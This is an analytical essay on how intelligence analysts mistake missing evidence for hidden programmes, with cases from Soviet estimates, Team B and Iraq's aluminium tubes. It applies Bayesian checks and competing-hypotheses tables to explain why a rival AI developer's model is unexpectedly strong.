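AI research could be an even more important exception. If AI helps companies build better AI faster, a few of them could pull ahead while the rest of the economy changes very little. Adoption surveys would not show this, because MiniMax would be counted as a company that uses AI at work whether AI drafted its emails or wrote 80% of its code.

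## Checking the assumption without inventing hidden programmes

A rival may differ from one's own side in its methods, inputs or goals, so analysts have to take unfamiliar explanations seriously. But once they accept that a rival could be doing almost anything, they can explain away missing evidence by saying the rival has hidden it.

Clark imagines a security officer who learns that the Soviet embassy has a copy of a classified briefing and decides that there must be a microphone in the auditorium. Searchers search the room thoroughly and find nothing, so the officer replies that the Soviets would hardly put a microphone where anyone could find it. When an electronic sweep also finds nothing, the officer concludes that the Soviets have invented a microphone that sweeps cannot detect. Clark says people reasoned this way every day. One acquaintance was convinced that every Soviet satellite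 had a secret mission that nobody had found because nobody had looked hard enough.

### What a lack of evidence can show

An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. A search will normally find nothing if a rival has no secret programme, and will also find nothing if the rival has one and hides it perfectly. An empty search can therefore lower the probability of a secret programme or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

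Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of a secret programme, and that such a programme would escape a search 80% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 26%

If the search could never find the programme, the estimate stays at 30%. But silence can be suspicious when it is new. A laboratory that published every month and then suddenly stopped may have started secret work, because otherwise it would probably have kept publishing.

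As an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, Clark read in each year's estimates that the Soviets were probably developing a pulse-doppler radar for their fighters. Such a radar detects moving aircraft by the change in frequency of their echoes. The estimates also predicted a computerised air defence system like the American one, SAGE. As far as Clark could tell, the Soviets had built neither by 1974. The forecasts included no date by which the radar should have appeared, so another year without it never counted as evidence against the forecasts.

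### Team B and the hidden submarines

In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a group of outside experts led by Professor Richard Pipes, challenge its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B accused the official analysts of mirror imaging, which it called perhaps the gravest cause of their misunderstanding of Soviet aims.

American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. Navies usually track submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also studying other methods, including magnetism, lasers and submarine wakes. The official estimate in 1975 was that the Soviets had little chance of success within ten years.

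Team B had good reasons to question such a firm forecast. The agencies admitted that they knew little about where the Soviet research was heading, and American experts might have been dismissing these methods when the United States had done little work on them.

Team B then suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a working system in secret, because they had spent so much on the research that the team found the absence of one "difficult to understand". It had no direct evidence of a secret system. Heavy spending with no visible result is what one would expect if the problem was hard and the research had failed, but the team did not consider this possibility in its argument. It had made a good case for its more modest conclusion, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero and that neutral scientists should review the evidence.

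### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. In October 2002 most agencies told policymakers that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no such programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

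The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq confirms that the surprise of 1991 influenced the judgment. In November 1990 the agencies had thought Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned about the calutrons and the rest of Iraq's nuclear work. The Commission found that analysts in 2002, worried about being fooled again, systematically discounted the possibility that the tubes were for rockets. When Iraq said that they were, the CIA called this a probable cover story. Analysts were now treating both confirming and contrary facts as evidence for centrifuges, so almost nothing could have disproved the theory.

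*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) gives a similar account. In it, a person who had received classified briefings says that the CIA blamed the Department of Energy for underestimating Iraq before 1991 and was determined not to let it happen again.

Albright's figures show how well the tubes matched Iraq's rockets.

| | Diameter | Length | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq ordered | 81 mm | 900 mm | 3.3 mm |
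| Tubes for Iraq's existing rockets | 81 mm | 900 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe-type centrifuge of that diameter | 81 mm | under about 400 mm | about 1 mm |

To make centrifuges like Zippe's, Iraq would have had to cut the tubes to less than half their length and thin their walls by more than two-thirds.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, still called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. It said their tolerances, or permitted variations in size, were too tight. The WMD Commission found that the Center did not know the tolerances of Iraq's rocket, of the Italian Medusa rocket that Iraq copied, or of comparable American rockets.

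The Center later drew up a chart comparing the Iraqi tubes with two American rockets, the Mark 40 and the Mark 66. The Iraqi tubes looked very different, but *Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004) points out that they were identical to the ones Iraq had been using for over a decade. Even the comparison itself was misleading. The chart left out 25 pages of detailed tolerances for the Mark 66, and the Department of Energy judged that the Mark 66's tubes were more precisely made than the Iraqi ones. The Mark 66 also used the same alloy as the Iraqi tubes.

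The assessment of the tubes therefore involved both errors. Analysts who were determined not to underestimate Iraq believed in a hidden programme on too little evidence, and they supported that belief by using American rockets as the standard for what a rocket needs.

Iraq wanted precise tubes for mundane reasons. Its rockets scattered too widely, and the head of its military industries demanded quick results. Engineers had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications and hoped this would help. The rocket explanation still left some puzzles, since Iraq was also accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets.

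Albright also blames the Bush administration, which needed public support for a war, and asks whether some agencies voted with it. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

### Starting from the rival's own designs

After the mistakes about the SS-6 rocket, Wonus proposed that when analysts have to make an assumption, they should base it on the other country's earlier designs or other evidence about that country, and seldom on their own country's designs. Analysts following this rule would have looked first at Iraq's existing rocket when assessing the tubes.

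The rule is harder to apply when a rival's past supports more than one prediction. Both sides in the argument over centrifuges relied on Iraq's history. The CIA thought Iraq would return to its old aluminium designs, because it had built those without much foreign help. The Department of Energy expected Iraq to use the more advanced design that German engineers had helped it develop before the Gulf War. Iraq's prototype of that design could separate uranium four to five times as well as a centrifuge made from the tubes.

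Past designs are also little help when a rival tries something for the first time, as Iraq did with calutrons. Wonus's rule is a good way to choose a first guess, but the analyst then has to test that guess.

### Listing and testing assumptions

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what must be true for their conclusion to hold. For each assumption they note what supports it and how they could find out if it is wrong. A list for the tubes might have included these:

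- Iraq would not order such precise tubes for a rocket.
- Iraq would choose an inefficient centrifuge over a better one it had already tested.
- Iraq could obtain the other parts without anyone noticing.

The assumption about precision was easy to test. A CIA officer suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

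The assumption about the other parts also looked weak. Albright calculates that 25,000 centrifuges would need 50,000 end caps, 25,000 upper bearings and 25,000 lower bearings. Iraq had made little effort to hide its order for the tubes, so one would expect some sign of orders for these parts as well, but nobody had detected any.

A written list also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions, each 85% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The conclusion is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though the analyst can be fairly sure of each assumption.

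### Comparing explanations

Heuer's best-known remedy for confirmation bias is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well does not help analysts choose between them.

Here is a small version for the tubes, using only evidence available before the war.

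| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought through middlemen | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Fits, as a cover story | Fits |
| The alloy was very strong | Fits | Fits |
| The tolerances were unusual | Fits poorly: too loose | Fits poorly: tighter than necessary |
| The tubes matched Iraq's existing rockets | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Nobody saw orders for matching parts | Fits poorly | Fits |

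The match with Iraq's rockets and the missing orders are the only evidence that distinguishes the two explanations, and both favour rockets. Iraq was under sanctions and would have needed middlemen for either purpose, so its use of them, though it looked suspicious, favours neither explanation.

Analysts can also put rough numbers on such a comparison. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an exact match with Iraq's rocket tubes is 20 times as likely when the tubes are for rockets as when they are for centrifuges, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 20, or 1 to 5, which is a 17% chance of centrifuges. The 20 is a guess, but even 5 would lower the chance to 44%.

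ACH cannot help if nobody lists the true explanation, and people can disagree about which evidence fits which explanation. CIA analysts, for example, would have filled in the row on tolerances differently, because they thought such precise tubes pointed to centrifuges.

### Asking a separate team

A second group may notice an assumption that the first group has stopped questioning. By mid-1962, neither side in the dispute over the size of the Soviet SS-8 missile could assess the evidence objectively. Clark says a reasonably impartial committee broke the deadlock.

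Team B was a less convincing experiment. By the team's own account, the organisers deliberately chose people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat, then asked them whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. Such a group could find real weaknesses in an estimate, but it was likely to reach a gloomier conclusion whatever the evidence. A third team told to argue that the estimates were too gloomy would have made the experiment fairer.

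Separate teams should also not share their conclusions until both have finished, as ChinaTalk's two analysts did when they estimated China's computing power. In the dispute over the tubes, the CIA became more confident when the Army's rocket experts agreed with it. But those experts said they had never received the Department of Energy's detailed report on Iraq's rocket tubes, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

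Consulting more people does not remove an error they all share. Suppose 16 analysts estimate a quantity. Each makes a random error of about 20%, and all are a further 10% too high because they assume the rival uses American methods. Averaging their answers cuts the random error to 20 ÷ √16, or 5%, but the average is still 10% too high.

### Using physics to set limits

Even when physical laws do not rule out a hidden system, they can show what the rival would need to build it. In the early 1970s a senior official suggested that the Soviets might be planning to put ultraviolet lasers into orbit, 25,000 miles up, to destroy American warheads in space. Even a perfect laser beam spreads out. The width of its central spot at the target is about

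2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

At a wavelength of 0.3 micrometres and a distance of 40,000 kilometres, a one-metre mirror gives a spot about 29 metres wide, and a ten-metre mirror gives one about three metres wide. The weapon was therefore physically possible, but the Soviets would have needed an enormous mirror in orbit and a very powerful laser, and analysts could have looked for signs of either. Clark and fellow analysts spent a lot of time on the idea before concluding that the programme did not exist.

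A similar calculation helps assess Team B's argument about submarines. The team mentioned an advance that had doubled the range of airborne magnetic detectors to a mile or more. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour and detecting submarines up to a mile away on either side can search 400 square miles an hour. It would need 2,500 hours to search a million square miles, while the submarine kept moving. The detector would be useful to a navy that already knew roughly where to look, but searching an ocean with it would take a very large fleet of aircraft. Wake detection and the other methods would need their own calculations.

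### Whether these techniques improve judgment

Intelligence agencies were teaching ACH long before anyone had tested it rigorously. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked analysts from the same cohort, some of whom had just learned the method, to judge how probable several hypotheses were. The analysts using ACH were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less coherent, meaning they followed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, less closely.

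A statistical correction helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work without it. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

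In a separate experiment, the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. The possibility that someone was deceiving them had the most influence on how credible participants found information. Analysts of Iraq also suspected deception, and ACH offers little protection against that suspicion if they can mark any awkward fact as a cover story.

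The layout of an ACH table may affect confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested 161 people and found that those who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to show the bias. The usual ACH layout, with the hypotheses in columns, gave no such benefit.

These results are discouraging for a method that agencies have taught so widely, but an experiment that gives everyone the same evidence cannot test one possible benefit, which is that the method encourages people to look for more. The CIA's worst mistake in the tubes case was turning down the chance to get the Medusa's specifications. A table with an empty row for them might have made that refusal harder to justify, though nobody has shown that it would.

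General training in judging probabilities has a better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Training that lasted less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6–11%. In its simplest form, the score for one forecast is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens scores 0.09. An improvement of 6–11% would take an average score of 0.20 down to somewhere between 0.178 and 0.188. That is a small gain, but a cheap one. The tournaments were about world politics, so the gain might be different for questions about foreign technology.

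Another easy step is to make people argue against their own views. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis notes that people can produce reasons against an explanation they favour if required to.

An analyst warned only about mirror imaging may start to believe more stories about strange foreign programmes without getting better at telling which are true. Many analysts of Iraq seem to have reacted this way to 1991.

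### Four explanations for a strong AI model

Suppose a rival releases a model whose benchmark score suggests five times as much training compute as outsiders think the developer used. The developer may have had more chips than outsiders knew about, or better algorithms. It may have distilled another company's model. Or it may have trained its model specifically for the benchmark, so that the score exaggerates the model's ability. The table gives rough estimates of how likely various observations are under each explanation.

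| Observation | Hidden compute | Better algorithms | Distillation | Training for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results on new private tests | Likely | Likely | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
| Outsiders reproduce the saving from the published method, without a teacher model | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Another company's records show mass collection of its model's answers | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible |
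| Large unexplained purchases or rentals of chips | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Low prices | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Too little capacity to serve all customers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hiring of engineers to train large models | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Direct tests are the best place to start, because they are cheap and can largely settle whether the developer trained for the benchmark. The tester has to compare results from similar tests. DeepSeek V4 did much worse on the private programming test PortBench than in a mathematics contest, but that does not prove that DeepSeek trained it for the contest, because the two measure different skills. A better check would use new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. If the rival model's score fell much further on these than other models' scores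 did, training for the benchmark would be the likely reason.

Published methods are useful when outsiders can try them on a known number of chips. The outsiders have to start from a model and data that contain no answers from the suspected teacher model, or they may reproduce the effect of distillation and credit it to the algorithm. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the developer may have left an important detail out of the published description.

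Account records don't show how much the collected answers helped, so testers could also look for gaps in the model's knowledge. Distilled models often miss obscure facts, but so do small models, whether or not they were distilled.

Prices reveal little about training. A developer can charge less because its model is cheap to run, because it saved money on research, or because it is willing to lose money to win customers. Capacity is also ambiguous. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3, so it was short of chips for customers then, but it could have been keeping many others for research. Plenty of capacity shows what chips a company has now, not what it used to train the model last year.

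Hiring is no better as evidence, because a company needs skilled engineers under all four explanations. Chip purchases are more useful if investigators can connect them to the developer. Traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in recent Chinese models suggest that their developers had access to restricted hardware, but do not show how much.

Anyone who suspects hidden compute should say how much, because a suspicion with no figure is as hard to disprove as Clark's undetectable microphone. Training with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s and 320 megawatts, on the assumptions used earlier for smaller runs. Investigators could look for the buildings, the power supply or the rental contracts, including in other countries, and finding none would be strong evidence against the theory. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about three megawatts, so finding nothing would be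 much weaker evidence.

The next table gives an invented case in which an analyst starts by thinking the four explanations equally likely. The analyst expects the model to do well on private tests 90% of the time if the explanation is hidden compute or better algorithms, 70% if it is distillation, and 10% if it is training for the benchmark. The analyst also expects outsiders to reproduce the saving 70% of the time if the explanation is better algorithms, and 10% otherwise. The model does well on the private tests, and outsiders reproduce the saving.

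| Explanation | At the start | After the private tests | After outsiders reproduce the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden compute | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| Better algorithms | 25% | 35% | 79% |
| Distillation | 25% | 27% | 9% |
| Training for the benchmark | 25% | 4% | 1% |

A low price would not change any of these percentages if it were equally likely under all four explanations.

The calculation treats the explanations as alternatives, but several could be true at once. A fivefold advantage could come from 1.25 times as many chips as outsiders thought, algorithms that are twice as efficient, and distillation that doubles the effect again. The percentages are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate first than for choosing a single explanation. If outsiders reproduce the method and find that it doubles efficiency, they still have a factor of 2.5 to explain. The remaining gap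 could be an ordinary error in estimating the rival's compute rather than a sign of a secret data centre, since Nesov's estimate for one of Anthropic's models was too high by a factor of about four.
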